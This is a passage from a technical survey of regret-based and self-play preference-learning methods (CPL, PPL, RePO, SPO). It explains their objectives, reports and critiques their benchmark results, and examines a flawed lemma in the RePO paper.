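CPL can still go wrong when the data cover only some of the actions. Suppose there are three actions in a state, and raters have compared only the first two, choosing each half the time. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these choices perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes the action that nobody has judged.

Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk by multiplying the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the loss in this example is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training now favours the first policy, which gives more probability to actions in the data.

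### How CPL performed

The main tests used MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Hejna and colleagues trained policies until they succeeded about half the time, recorded their behaviour and cut it into segments of 64 steps. They labelled the segments by regret, using value estimates from another policy trained until it always succeeded. No people labelled the segments, and the labels followed the preference model that CPL assumes.

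"Contrastive Preference Learning" compares CPL with two other methods that used the same data. Supervised training imitated all the recorded behaviour and then only the preferred segments. P-IQL learned a reward under the partial-return model and then trained a policy on it. Because the labels followed regret, this reward estimated the optimal advantage, as in the analysis by Knox and colleagues. The comparison with P-IQL therefore tests whether CPL does better than a method that treats the advantage as a reward.

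The table shows percentage success rates averaged over six tasks, from the version of the paper presented at a 2024 conference. The policy received either camera images or numerical measurements of the scene. The dense datasets had 2,500 segments, with every pair labelled. The sparse datasets had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons.

| Input and dataset | Supervised | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
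| Measurements, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Measurements, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Images, dense | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Images, sparse | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

CPL had the best average in every setting, but its lead over P-IQL was only 0.5 points with images and sparse labels. The lead was larger with dense labels, perhaps because each segment appeared in more comparisons. PPO, which collected another 3.84 million steps in the simulator, averaged about 60 per cent with measurements. The figures come from the best part of each training run, so they do not show how well a policy would do if the best stopping point were unknown.

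When trained on images, CPL also took less time than P-IQL (10.2 hours versus 16.5) and used fewer parameters (2.1 million versus 9.6 million).

Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL with preferences from people on simulated walking and hopping robots. These datasets had only 100 or 500 labels, so the researchers first trained a model to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, and then used its predictions to label many more pairs. Preference Transformer is another method that learns a reward before training a policy:

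| Robot and data | Human labels | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, including expert behaviour | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, recorded during training | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, including expert behaviour | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, recorded during training | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL did much better than the others in one case and much worse in another. Hejna and colleagues suggest the poor result may come from how the labels were made, because one person had followed rules planned in advance and may not have judged by regret. These results show that CPL can learn from a few human labels, but they are weak evidence that people judge by regret.

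### Two definitions of regret

CPL measures the regret of an action as V* − Q*, which assumes that behaviour after the action is optimal. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes V* − Q^μ, where μ is the behaviour policy that generated the segment. This assumes that the same policy continues after the action, even if it is suboptimal.

The two definitions can rank actions differently. Suppose a model can try a hard method or a routine method on a mathematics problem, and a correct answer is worth 10 points. The hard method has more potential, but the behaviour policy often makes mistakes when it tries to finish it. If the bonus for randomness is left out, the best possible value is 9:

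| | Hard method | Routine method |
|---|---|---|
| Q*, expected points with the best continuation | 9 | 7 |
| Q^μ, expected points if μ continues | 4 | 6 |
| V* − Q* | 0 | 2 |
| V* − Q^μ | 5 | 3 |

The hard method has less regret under the first definition, and the routine method has less under the second. The first definition is better for training a policy that can learn to finish the hard method. The second may better describe the preferences of a rater who has watched this model try the hard method and usually fail.

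Cho and colleagues argue that ignoring the behaviour policy leads to what they call likelihood mismatch. Suppose a quarter of the comparisons are between segments from an optimal policy and the rest are between segments from the weaker policy in the table. If raters judge by V* − Q^μ, the hard method wins 88 per cent of the optimal policy's comparisons but only 12 per cent of the weaker policy's, which is 31 per cent overall.

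CPL has no record of which policy produced each segment, so it treats the conflicting labels as noise in a single preference. With α = 1, it would learn to choose the hard method 31 per cent of the time, although the best policy chooses it 88 per cent of the time. Cho and colleagues describe the error as attributing differences between policies to chance in the environment. Policy-labeled preference learning (PPL) avoids this error by recording which policy produced each segment.

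This mismatch arises only if the behaviour policy affects raters' choices in this way. If raters judged each method by its best continuation, both sets of labels would favour the hard method and CPL would learn the right policy.

### Adding the behaviour policy to the objective

PPL needs to express V* − Q^μ in terms of policies alone, as CPL did for V* − Q*. The immediate reward is the same in Q* and Q^μ, so they differ only in what happens from the next state, s′:

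Q*(s, a) − Q^μ(s, a) = γ × average of [V*(s′) − V^μ(s′)]

The difference between the two state values has two parts. One is the cost of choosing the next action as μ would, and the other is the cost of continuing with μ after that action:

V*(s) − V^μ(s) = α KL(μ ‖ π*) + average of [Q*(s, a) − Q^μ(s, a)]

The KL divergence compares the two policies' action probabilities in state s, and the average is over actions drawn from μ. Substituting each equation into the other, step after step, gives:

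Q*(s, a) − Q^μ(s, a) = α × D

D is the expected discounted sum of these KL divergences over the states that μ visits after the action. Cho and colleagues call it the sequential KL divergence. For example, if μ chooses equally between two actions in a state where the best policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that state adds 0.51 to D before discounting.

Adding V* − Q* = −α log π*(a | s) to both sides gives the regret that PPL uses:

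V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a) = −α log π*(a | s) + α × D

PPL replaces π* with the policy being trained and inserts this regret into the preference formula. Training makes the preferred segment's actions more likely, as in CPL. It also moves the policy towards the behaviour policy that produced the preferred segment and away from the one that produced the rejected segment.

One drawback is that adding up this regret over a segment counts some mistakes repeatedly. A mistake that μ is likely to make at the tenth step adds to the regret at each of the first nine steps as well as at the tenth. With V* − Q*, each mistake counts only once.

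Calculating D exactly would require new runs from every step of every segment. Cho and colleagues approximate it by averaging over the next L steps of the recorded segment, which also keeps the term from growing with L. With L = 0, the extra term disappears and PPL becomes CPL.

### Results on data of mixed quality

Cho and colleagues used the same six robot-arm tasks, including the behaviour that Hejna and colleagues had recorded from policies that succeeded about half the time. They also made mixed datasets by combining behaviour from policies with success rates of 20 and 50 per cent. Their labels came from simulated regret, not people. The table shows average success rates in per cent:

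| Dataset | Supervised | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar quality, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| Similar quality, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed quality, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed quality, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

On the mixed datasets, PPL did better than CPL on all six tasks. Its largest gain was in picking objects from a bin, where its success rate with sparse labels was 83.8 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent for CPL. PPL had a higher average than P-IQL with about 6 per cent as many parameters. However, P-IQL did better on two of the six tasks with dense labels and three with sparse labels, including opening a door with both types of label.

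On the dense dataset of similar quality, CPL averaged 50.9 per cent here and finished behind P-IQL, whereas in its original tests it averaged 66.6 per cent and finished ahead. Cho and colleagues took their value estimates from a model they had not retrained on the recorded behaviour, which they say may have made their labels noisier. CPL's advantage over learning a reward may therefore depend on accurate labels.

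Cho and colleagues also tested PPL without knowledge of the behaviour policies, assuming instead that each segment came from a policy certain to take the recorded actions. Performance fell only slightly on data of similar quality but substantially on mixed data. This suggests that knowing the behaviour policies helps most when they differ, as the theory predicts.

The gain is harder to attribute to a better model of preferences. The labels relied on value estimates from a policy that always succeeded, much as in CPL. If those estimates were based on near-optimal behaviour after each action, the labels were closer to V* − Q* than to the regret in PPL's preference model. The KL term might then have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to successful behaviour. Testing which definition of regret better predicts people's judgements of segments from known policies would separate these explanations.

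## RePO, a regret-based method for language models

CPL and PPL were designed for any sequence of decisions, but their main tests used simulated robots. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to text. Their method, regret-based preference optimisation (RePO), keeps PPL's definition of regret, in which the behaviour policy μ continues after each action. It replaces PPL's bonus for randomness with the KL penalty usually used with language models. Like DPO, RePO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and needs no reward model. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, use the same name for an unrelated method. Their name comes from ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

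Kim and colleagues intend RePO for tasks without a reliable verifier, such as customer service and teaching. RePO changes how people's judgements are interpreted during training, but does not make them easier to collect.

### Judging an unfinished answer

One of the paper's examples is a word problem that asks how many dozen eggs Alice eats in four weeks if she eats three every morning and Bob eats two. Suppose one answer starts by working out that Alice eats 21 eggs a week, and another starts by adding Bob's eggs to hers. A verifier that checks only the final answer has not yet rewarded either. Most readers would still prefer the first opening, because they can see how it leads to 84 eggs, or seven dozen.

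People rate an unfinished answer by imagining how it will continue, which Kim and colleagues call prospective judgement. A reader who expects the first answer to go wrong later might not prefer it.

Automatic labels for reasoning steps also depend on a continuation. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, popularised producing them without human annotators. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. If six of eight completions are correct, the label is 0.75.

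Such a label estimates an action value, Q^μ, where μ is the model that wrote the completions, but developers often treat it as a reward for the step. Adding these labels up as if they were rewards counts the same success repeatedly. Three steps labelled 0.75 would total 2.25, although a correct answer is worth only 1. The change from one label to the next is more informative. If the label falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the latest step probably contained a mistake. The label also depends on μ, since a weak model may fail to complete a solution that started correctly.

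RePO learns from comparisons between responses, without generating completions or labeling individual steps. Its formula accounts for the continuation using the probabilities that μ assigns to later text.

The other part of the argument is that people compare what happened with what could have happened. In an example from a poster by Kim and colleagues, action A earns 2 points when an alternative would have earned 3, and action B earns 1 point when the alternative would have earned 0. A has the higher reward, but its regret is 1 and B's is 0, so Kim and colleagues claim that people would choose B.

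This reversal can happen only if A and B come from different states, because two actions in the same state have the same best alternative. If each complete response counts as one decision, then of two responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher reward always has the lower regret. The reversal could matter when raters compare solutions that have reached different stages, or conversations that have taken different turns.

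As evidence for this account of human judgement, Kim and colleagues cite psychological work by Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and others on how people imagine future outcomes and unrealised alternatives. That work makes it plausible that raters consider regret, but the formula also requires them to expect the continuation that μ would write. A rater usually doesn't know which model wrote a response or how well that model tends to finish. In Kim and colleagues' setup, the rater sees the complete response and has no need to imagine the rest.

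### Regret relative to a reference policy

The derivation treats each token or reasoning step as an action and charges the KL penalty at every step. With this penalty in place of the bonus for randomness, CPL's identity contains the log-ratio to the reference policy instead of log π*:

V*(s) − Q*(s, a) = −α log[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

If μ continues instead of the best policy, its later choices add the same cost as in PPL, α × D, where D is the sequential KL divergence. The new penalty leaves D unchanged because the π_ref terms cancel in each later state:

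average of Q* over μ's choices − α KL(μ ‖ π_ref) = V* − α KL(μ ‖ π*)

The full regret is then:

V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a) = −α (log[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] − D)

For example, suppose the reference policy takes a step with probability 0.5 and the best policy takes it with probability 0.8. With α = 1, the log-ratio is 0.47. If μ would continue as the best policy does, D is 0 and the regret is −0.47. If μ would next choose evenly between two options that the best policy picks with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, D is 0.51 and the regret is 0.04. A good step therefore loses its advantage if the model is likely to follow it with poor choices. Regret can be negative here because V* includes the KL penalty for the current choice and Q^μ does not.

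Kim and colleagues emphasise that this regret does not depend on the reward's zero point. Many different rewards lead to the same best policy. Let b be any function of the text so far that is zero when the response ends, and suppose b(s) − γb(s′) is added to the reward for each step, where s′ is the next state. The amount subtracted at one step is added back at the next, so V*(s) and Q^μ(s, a) both rise by b(s) and the regret stays the same. For example, if V*(s) is 6, Q^μ(s, a) is 5 and b(s) is 10, the two values become 16 and 15, and the regret is still 1.

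The partial return of an unfinished answer does change. With γ = 1, the steps up to state s gain a total of b(prompt) − b(s). If b is 10 where one unfinished answer stops and 0 where another stops, the comparison between them shifts by 10 points. A method that interprets preferences between unfinished answers as comparisons of partial returns therefore needs a convention for choosing b. GRPO sets the zero point by subtracting the group's average reward. Another proposal gives "I don't know" a reward of 0, correct answers a positive reward and wrong answers a negative one. Kim and colleagues consider it an advantage that RePO needs no such convention.

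This advantage is small for complete responses. Two responses to the same prompt both gain b(prompt), so the shift also cancels in DPO, as α log Z(x) did. All of Kim's training pairs are complete responses to the same prompt, except in one experiment with truncated answers.

### What the sampled estimate does

As in PPL, calculating D exactly would be too costly, so Kim and colleagues use the rest of the recorded response as a single sample. If o_t is token t of a response with T tokens, its score is:

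α log[π(o_t) / π_ref(o_t)] + α × average of log[π(o_k) / μ(o_k)] over the later tokens o_k

Each probability is conditional on the text before the token, and π is the policy being trained, which RePO uses in place of π*. The last token's score has only the first term because no tokens follow it. RePO adds up the scores in each response and puts the difference between the two totals into the logistic formula.

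The estimate needs the probability that μ gave to each token, which developers can record when they generate a response. Existing datasets often lack these probabilities, and models from different families may split text into different tokens. For such cases, Kim and colleagues propose RePO_det, which treats the response as if μ had been certain to write it, so every μ(o_k) is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

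Collecting the terms for each token shows that both versions are closer to DPO than the theory suggests. The recorded log-probabilities under μ are fixed numbers, as are those under the reference policy. Only log π changes during training, so a response's total score has the form:

α × [w₁ log π(o₁) + w₂ log π(o₂) + … + w_T log π(o_T)] + a constant

In DPO, every weight w is 1. In RePO, a token also appears in the averages for all the tokens before it. The average for token 1 of a four-token response covers three tokens, so it adds 1/3 to the weight of each. The average for token 2 adds 1/2 to the last two weights, and the average for token 3 adds 1 to the last:

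| Token | DPO weight | RePO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 + 1/3 = 1.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.83 |

In a 300-token response, the last token has a weight of about 7.3. The last 16 tokens have 13 per cent of the total weight, compared with 5 per cent in DPO.

The log-probabilities from μ affect only the constant, so they add an offset inside the logistic. The offset changes how strongly training responds to a pair and the target gap in probability, but not the relative weights of the tokens. RePO_det has the same weights with a different offset. As trained, both versions are therefore DPO with extra weight on later tokens and an offset that varies by pair. Kim and colleagues do not describe their method this way, but it follows from their loss.

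The offset can still matter. Suppose a preferred response has 50 tokens, a rejected one has 60, and the starting policy gives every token a probability of 0.8. With α = 1, RePO_det initially gives the shorter response a 90 per cent chance of winning, because the longer one's log-probability is the sum of more negative terms. If the longer response were preferred, the correct label would have only a 10 per cent chance, and the training signal would be about nine times as strong. DPO starts at 50 per cent in both cases, as does RePO if μ also gave each token a probability of 0.8. Recording μ's probabilities can therefore correct for length, even though it does not change the weights.

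When μ is the same as the policy being trained, the exact RePO formula reduces to DPO, as the poster says, because the KL divergence is zero and at its minimum. The poster's claim does not hold for the sampled version. Each log[π(o_k) / μ(o_k)] starts at zero, but raising the probability of o_k still raises the score, so later tokens keep their extra weight.

Using one recorded continuation also weakens the link with prospective judgement. The exact D averages over all the continuations μ might have generated after a step, but the estimate uses only the recorded one, which the rater has already read and judged.

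### Preferences from a model and an answer key

Kim's experiments used automatic rather than human preference labels. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* describes automatic labelling for both of its datasets, although its abstract on the conference website refers to "human-annotated preference datasets".

For general requests, Kim and colleagues took about 16,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. Four Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each wrote one response to every prompt. GPT-5-mini scored the responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average score became the preferred one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one.

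The mathematics pairs came from the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each question, and an exact-match rule marked them correct or wrong. The team discarded questions whose answers were all correct or all wrong. For each remaining question, they took up to two correct and two wrong answers and paired each correct one with each wrong one. The paper reports a total of about 69,000 pairs in the main text and about 63,000 in the appendix.

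These labels can test whether RePO trains a better model, but not whether people judge by regret. An exact-match label depends only on the final answer, not on what the model might have done instead. GPT-5-mini scored each response under a written guideline, without being instructed to consider alternatives. The mathematics data also came from a single behaviour policy, so RePO had no differences between policies to correct for. PPL's argument for recording the behaviour policy is based on likelihood mismatch, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of mismatch caused by chance in the environment does not arise in text, where adding a token always leads to the same next state.

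A direct test would have people compare unfinished solutions for which partial return and regret predict different choices. Showing them how each model usually finishes such solutions would also test whether μ belongs in the formula.

### Results against DPO and KTO

Kim and colleagues compared RePO with DPO, three DPO variants and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from individual responses labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. Let u be α times the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, and let z be a baseline equal to α times the policy's average KL divergence from the reference. Training raises logistic(u − z) for good responses and logistic(z − u) for bad ones.

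The logistic curve is steepest when u equals z, where its slope is 0.25. When they differ by 3, the slope is only 0.045. KTO therefore makes only small updates for responses far from the baseline, even those on the wrong side of it, while DPO makes its largest updates for the pairs the policy gets most wrong. KTO's name refers to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and mind losses more. KTO can weight bad responses more heavily than good ones for this reason, but Kim and colleagues weighted both equally.

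In the experiments on general requests, the team trained two Qwen3 base models using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard give win rates in per cent, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10. The adjusted AlpacaEval figure corrects for the judge's preference for longer responses:

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, GPT-4.1 | MT-Bench, GPT-5.1 |
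|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 8.27 | 6.05 | 10.4 | 5.09 | 4.41 |
| 1.7B | DPO | 23.90 | 25.84 | 23.4 | 6.00 | 4.81 |
| 1.7B | KTO | 34.73 | 38.93 | 30.4 | 6.92 | 5.32 |
| 1.7B | RePO | 36.61 | 43.66 | 27.1 | 6.88 | 5.43 |
| 1.7B | RePO_det | 34.95 | 41.42 | 26.6 | 6.89 | 5.16 |
| 4B | None | 12.80 | 11.62 | 25.4 | 5.56 | 4.83 |
| 4B | DPO | 32.89 | 33.92 | 44.5 | 6.79 | 5.74 |
| 4B | KTO | 52.31 | 55.78 | 63.9 | 8.22 | 6.93 |
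| 4B | RePO | 55.08 | 60.12 | 60.1 | 8.09 | 6.78 |
| 4B | RePO_det | 51.66 | 55.53 | 59.9 | 8.18 | 6.97 |

RePO did much better than DPO on every measure, but its advantage over KTO is less clear. With the larger model, RePO led on AlpacaEval, while KTO scored higher than RePO on Arena-Hard and with both MT-Bench judges. Kim and colleagues write that RePO consistently outperforms existing baselines, but they also call its performance competitive with KTO's. The second description fits the table better.

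RePO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval exceeded its length-adjusted rate by 5 to 7 points, compared with 3 to 4 for KTO and 1 to 2 for DPO. RePO may therefore have encouraged longer responses. Language models judged both the training pairs and all of these tests, so the results do not show what people would prefer.

In mathematics, the table gives the percentage of correct answers. GSM8K and MATH resemble the training questions, and MATH-500 is a subset of MATH's test questions. AMC23 (American competition problems) and Minerva (technical problems at university level) are less like the training data:

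| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH | MATH-500 | AMC23 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 61.71 | 48.50 | 48.60 | 30.00 | 9.60 |
| 1.7B | DPO | 77.33 | 53.44 | 52.80 | 32.50 | 16.91 |
| 1.7B | KTO | 79.68 | 54.42 | 56.60 | 35.00 | 17.28 |
| 1.7B | RePO | 80.52 | 54.50 | 57.40 | 30.00 | 20.59 |
| 1.7B | RePO_det | 80.74 | 54.84 | 54.40 | 25.00 | 25.74 |
| 4B | None | 78.77 | 61.20 | 64.20 | 32.50 | 19.90 |
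| 4B | DPO | 87.87 | 56.66 | 57.80 | 35.00 | 27.21 |
| 4B | KTO | 90.83 | 67.38 | 67.60 | 55.00 | 25.74 |
| 4B | RePO | 90.60 | 65.54 | 66.20 | 42.50 | 22.43 |
| 4B | RePO_det | 91.05 | 65.72 | 65.40 | 47.50 | 23.50 |

With the 4-billion-parameter model, KTO beat RePO on all five tests and RePO_det on four. DPO beat both versions of RePO on Minerva. The largest gap, on AMC23, is weaker evidence than its size suggests because that test has only 40 problems, each worth 2.5 points. DPO lowered the larger model's scores on MATH and MATH-500, which accounts for much of RePO's lead over DPO on those tests.

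The main figures come from one answer per question, generated by always taking the most probable token. Kim and colleagues also sampled answers with five random seeds. With the larger model, KTO again beat RePO on all five tests, including by 66.7 to 63.8 per cent on MATH and 26.8 to 21.7 on Minerva. With the smaller model, RePO led KTO on AMC23 and Minerva, and KTO led narrowly on the other three. The repeats account for chance in sampling answers but not for differences between training runs.

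The training settings also make the comparison harder to interpret. In mathematics, the team tuned the settings only for RePO and RePO_det, which then used a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. The team kept the other methods' settings largely uniform to isolate the effect of the objective, but RePO differed from them in both objective and learning rate. Part of its lead over DPO could come from the larger updates. KTO also had the lower rate, so its lead with the 4-billion-parameter model is more notable. The comparison on general requests is fairer because the team selected the same learning rate for every method.

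Tests on other model families are useful because some Qwen models can improve in mathematics even when trained with random rewards. The team trained two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the answers from the Qwen model. Llama splits text into different tokens, so they used RePO_det:

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH | MATH-500 | AMC23 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 20.02 | 10.14 | 9.20 | 2.50 | 8.46 |
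| Base | DPO | 44.50 | 13.46 | 11.80 | 10.00 | 9.19 |
| Base | KTO | 61.56 | 19.50 | 19.80 | 12.50 | 11.76 |
| Base | RePO_det | 62.17 | 21.30 | 21.60 | 10.00 | 9.19 |
| Instruct | None | 81.96 | 42.22 | 38.60 | 22.50 | 20.59 |
| Instruct | DPO | 77.63 | 34.64 | 35.00 | 17.50 | 17.65 |
| Instruct | KTO | 84.61 | 42.82 | 43.80 | 20.00 | 17.28 |
| Instruct | RePO_det | 80.44 | 46.46 | 47.40 | 22.50 | 19.85 |

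RePO_det had the best scores on MATH and MATH-500 with both models, but it slightly lowered the instruction-trained model's GSM8K score, while KTO raised it. RePO_det also matched or beat DPO on most of the tests with Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, so the benefit is not confined to Qwen models.

Kim and colleagues take these results as evidence that samples can reliably approximate the KL term. RePO_det is weak evidence for that because it does not use μ's probabilities. Its similarity to RePO is easier to explain by the token weights, which are identical in the two methods.

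All the methods tested learned from fixed data. For the mathematics questions, a program could also have checked new answers during training, so GRPO could have used correctness directly as its reward. The experiments did not include this, or reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on GPT-5-mini's labels. The results support using RePO instead of DPO on a fixed set of pairs, but don't show whether it can compete with RLVR or a learned reward model.

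### Training on truncated answers

Kim and colleagues also argue that RePO needs less data, because regret already favours complete successful answers over unfinished ones. To test this, they took correct answers from the mathematics pairs and cut off the last 16, 32, 48, 64 or 80 tokens, including the final answer. Each truncated answer became the rejected response in a new pair, with the original as the preferred one. They expected these pairs to help DPO and make little difference to RePO. The table gives the results with about 30,000 of them:

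| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | DPO | 72.55 | 52.14 |
| 1.7B | DPO with truncated answers | 77.71 | 53.52 |
| 1.7B | RePO | 80.52 | 54.50 |
| 1.7B | RePO with truncated answers | 80.29 | 55.26 |
| 4B | DPO | 85.22 | 63.70 |
| 4B | DPO with truncated answers | 88.63 | 64.46 |
| 4B | RePO | 90.60 | 65.54 |
| 4B | RePO with truncated answers | 90.98 | 65.46 |

The extra pairs raised DPO's GSM8K scores by 5.2 and 3.4 points but barely changed RePO's. They also brought DPO's scores for individual tokens closer to RePO's, reducing the average squared difference by about a fifth.

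However, the DPO scores without truncated answers do not match those in the main comparison, while the RePO scores do. In the main comparison, DPO scored 77.33 on GSM8K with the smaller model and 87.87 with the larger one, and truncated answers added only 0.4 and 0.8 points to those scores. On MATH, the larger model's DPO score without truncated answers was 56.66 in the main comparison and 63.70 in this one, so the gain could be 7.8 points or 0.8. The paper does not explain the difference, and the size of the benefit to DPO is uncertain until someone repeats both runs with the same settings.

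The theoretical argument has a problem too. Kim and colleagues offer a lemma stating that the regret of a correct final step is never higher than the average regret of μ's choices at an earlier step. It assumes that μ is at least as close to the best policy as to the reference policy:

ε = KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π*) ≥ 0

The proof works out the average regret at the earlier step as:

α [KL(μ ‖ π*) − KL(μ ‖ π_ref)] + α × average of D

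It then calls the bracket ε and concludes that the whole expression cannot be negative. But by the lemma's definition the bracket is −ε, so the conclusion does not follow. Kim and colleagues posted a copy in the conference's format in May 2026 that has the same mismatch, and their project page repeats the definition with the same sign.

A small example shows that the lemma is false as stated. Suppose μ is already the best policy. At an early step, it gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference policy gives each 0.5. The final step has only one possible token. With α = 1, ε is 0.37, so the assumption holds. D is 0, so the average regret at the early step is −0.37. The regret of the final step is 0, because both policies give its only token a probability of 1. The final step therefore has the higher regret, which contradicts the lemma.

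Reversing the sign of ε would repair the proof but change the assumption. μ would then have to be at least as close to the reference policy as to the best one, whereas Kim and colleagues argue that successful answers usually come from a μ closer to the best policy. The proof would also work under the original assumption if the average of D were at least as large as ε, meaning that μ was likely enough to go wrong later. Even a corrected lemma would compare single steps, while RePO compares totals over whole responses.

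The token weights suggest a simpler explanation for the experiment. A complete answer and its truncated version share every token up to the cut. In DPO, the terms for those tokens cancel, so these pairs mainly train the policy to write the missing ending. RePO already gives the ending more weight than DPO does. In a 300-token answer, the last 80 tokens have 44 per cent of the total weight in RePO and 27 per cent in DPO. Truncated answers may therefore help DPO but add little to RePO, because RePO's weights already emphasise the final answer, as the extra pairs do.

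Researchers could check this by training DPO with another set of token weights that also favours the ending, such as double weight on the last 80 tokens. If that did as well as RePO, the gain would come from emphasising the final answer and not from modelling regret. The same test on the UltraFeedback pairs would help show whether the explanation applies to general requests, where, unlike in mathematics, a response may not end in a final answer.

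## Self-play methods with a no-regret guarantee

In CPL, PPL and RePO, regret is what a single decision loses compared with the best decision in the same state. In game theory, a player's regret is the difference between its total payoff over many rounds and the most it could have received by making the same choice in every round. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. This kind of regret measures how well an algorithm learns and does not describe how people judge responses. Researchers use no-regret algorithms to train on cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which no reward model can represent.

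### Preferences that no score can represent

Suppose raters compare three responses to a prompt. They prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. If they compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score, so training on that reward does not change the policy. A policy that starts out giving A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each would stay that way, even though it would lose to C in 64 per cent of comparisons.

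Small changes in the data can also break the tie in scores. If raters prefer A to B 72 per cent of the time, A gets the highest score, and at 68 per cent B does. A policy that maximises the score would switch from always giving A to always giving B, and raters would still prefer another response to the one it gives about 70 per cent of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* makes this point with a similar example. Adding a paraphrase of B to the comparisons also gives A the highest score, because A then has two opponents that it usually beats.

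Choosing at random avoids the problem. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) define a von Neumann winner as a probability distribution over the options that no option beats more than half the time. In the example, this is the even mixture of A, B and C. Against A, the mixture wins 50 per cent of the time when it draws A, 30 per cent when it draws B and 70 per cent when it draws C, averaging 50 per cent. The same holds against B and C.

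John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a response and a rater picks the winner, so neither player can do better by changing strategy. Adding paraphrases of a response doesn't change the probabilities of the other responses, because the paraphrases only share the original's probability. If one response beats every other, the von Neumann winner always gives that response.

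The same game shows how the two meanings of regret differ. Suppose an opponent plays A, B and C in turn. In each round the best reply wins 70 per cent of the time and the even mixture wins 50 per cent, so the mixture does 20 percentage points worse than the best decision. But any single response played every round would also average 50 per cent, so the mixture has no regret in the game-theoretic sense.

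### How self-play finds the mixture

A standard way to find an equilibrium is to run two no-regret algorithms against each other. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that one algorithm is enough when the game is defined by preferences. Both players face the same game, so two copies of the algorithm with the same starting point would make the same moves. A single policy can therefore play against itself.

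Let W(y, π) be the chance that a rater prefers response y to one drawn from the policy π. The multiplicative-weights update, also known as Hedge, changes each response's probability according to this win rate:

next π(y) = π(y) × exp(η × W(y, π)) / Z

Here η is the step size, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the policy starts with 60 per cent on A and 20 per cent each on B and C. Their win rates against this policy are 50, 42 and 58 per cent. With η = 1, C rises to 21.6 per cent, B falls to 18.4 per cent and A stays close to 60 per cent. As C becomes more common, B's win rate improves because B beats C, and B's probability starts to recover.

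Low regret makes the average policy hard to beat, for a reason that takes three steps:

- A policy playing against itself wins exactly half the time in every round.
- A fixed response's average win rate over all the rounds equals its win rate against the average policy, which picks one of the past versions at random and draws a response from it.
- The regret per round is therefore the highest win rate that any response has against the average policy, minus one half.

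Guo, Mu and Yang (2024), in *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm*, give a limit of √(T ln N / 2) on Hedge's total regret over T rounds with N options, if it starts from an even mixture and uses a suitable η. With three options and 1,000 rounds, the limit is 23.4, or 0.023 per round, so no response can beat the average policy more than 52.3 per cent of the time. In this example, the even mixture is already the solution. For an uneven start, N in the formula becomes one divided by the smallest starting probability, so starting from 60, 20 and 20 per cent raises the maximum win rate to 52.8 per cent.

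The guarantee covers the average of the policies, not the latest one. In the example, every update takes the policy slightly further from the even mixture in KL divergence, so the versions spiral outward while their average approaches the mixture. To deploy the average of a language model's versions, a developer would have to store them all and pick one at random for each request.

Swamy and colleagues' self-play preference optimisation (SPO) compares several attempts with each other and uses each attempt's share of wins as its reward, much as Motwani and colleagues later did for single rubric criteria. They tested SPO on a choice among three options and on simulated robots, not on language models. With cyclic preferences among the three options, SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while training on a learned reward settled on a single option. When they reversed some labels at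 random, SPO did noticeably worse than a reward model on some tasks, which they had expected because a reward model averages out some of the noise.

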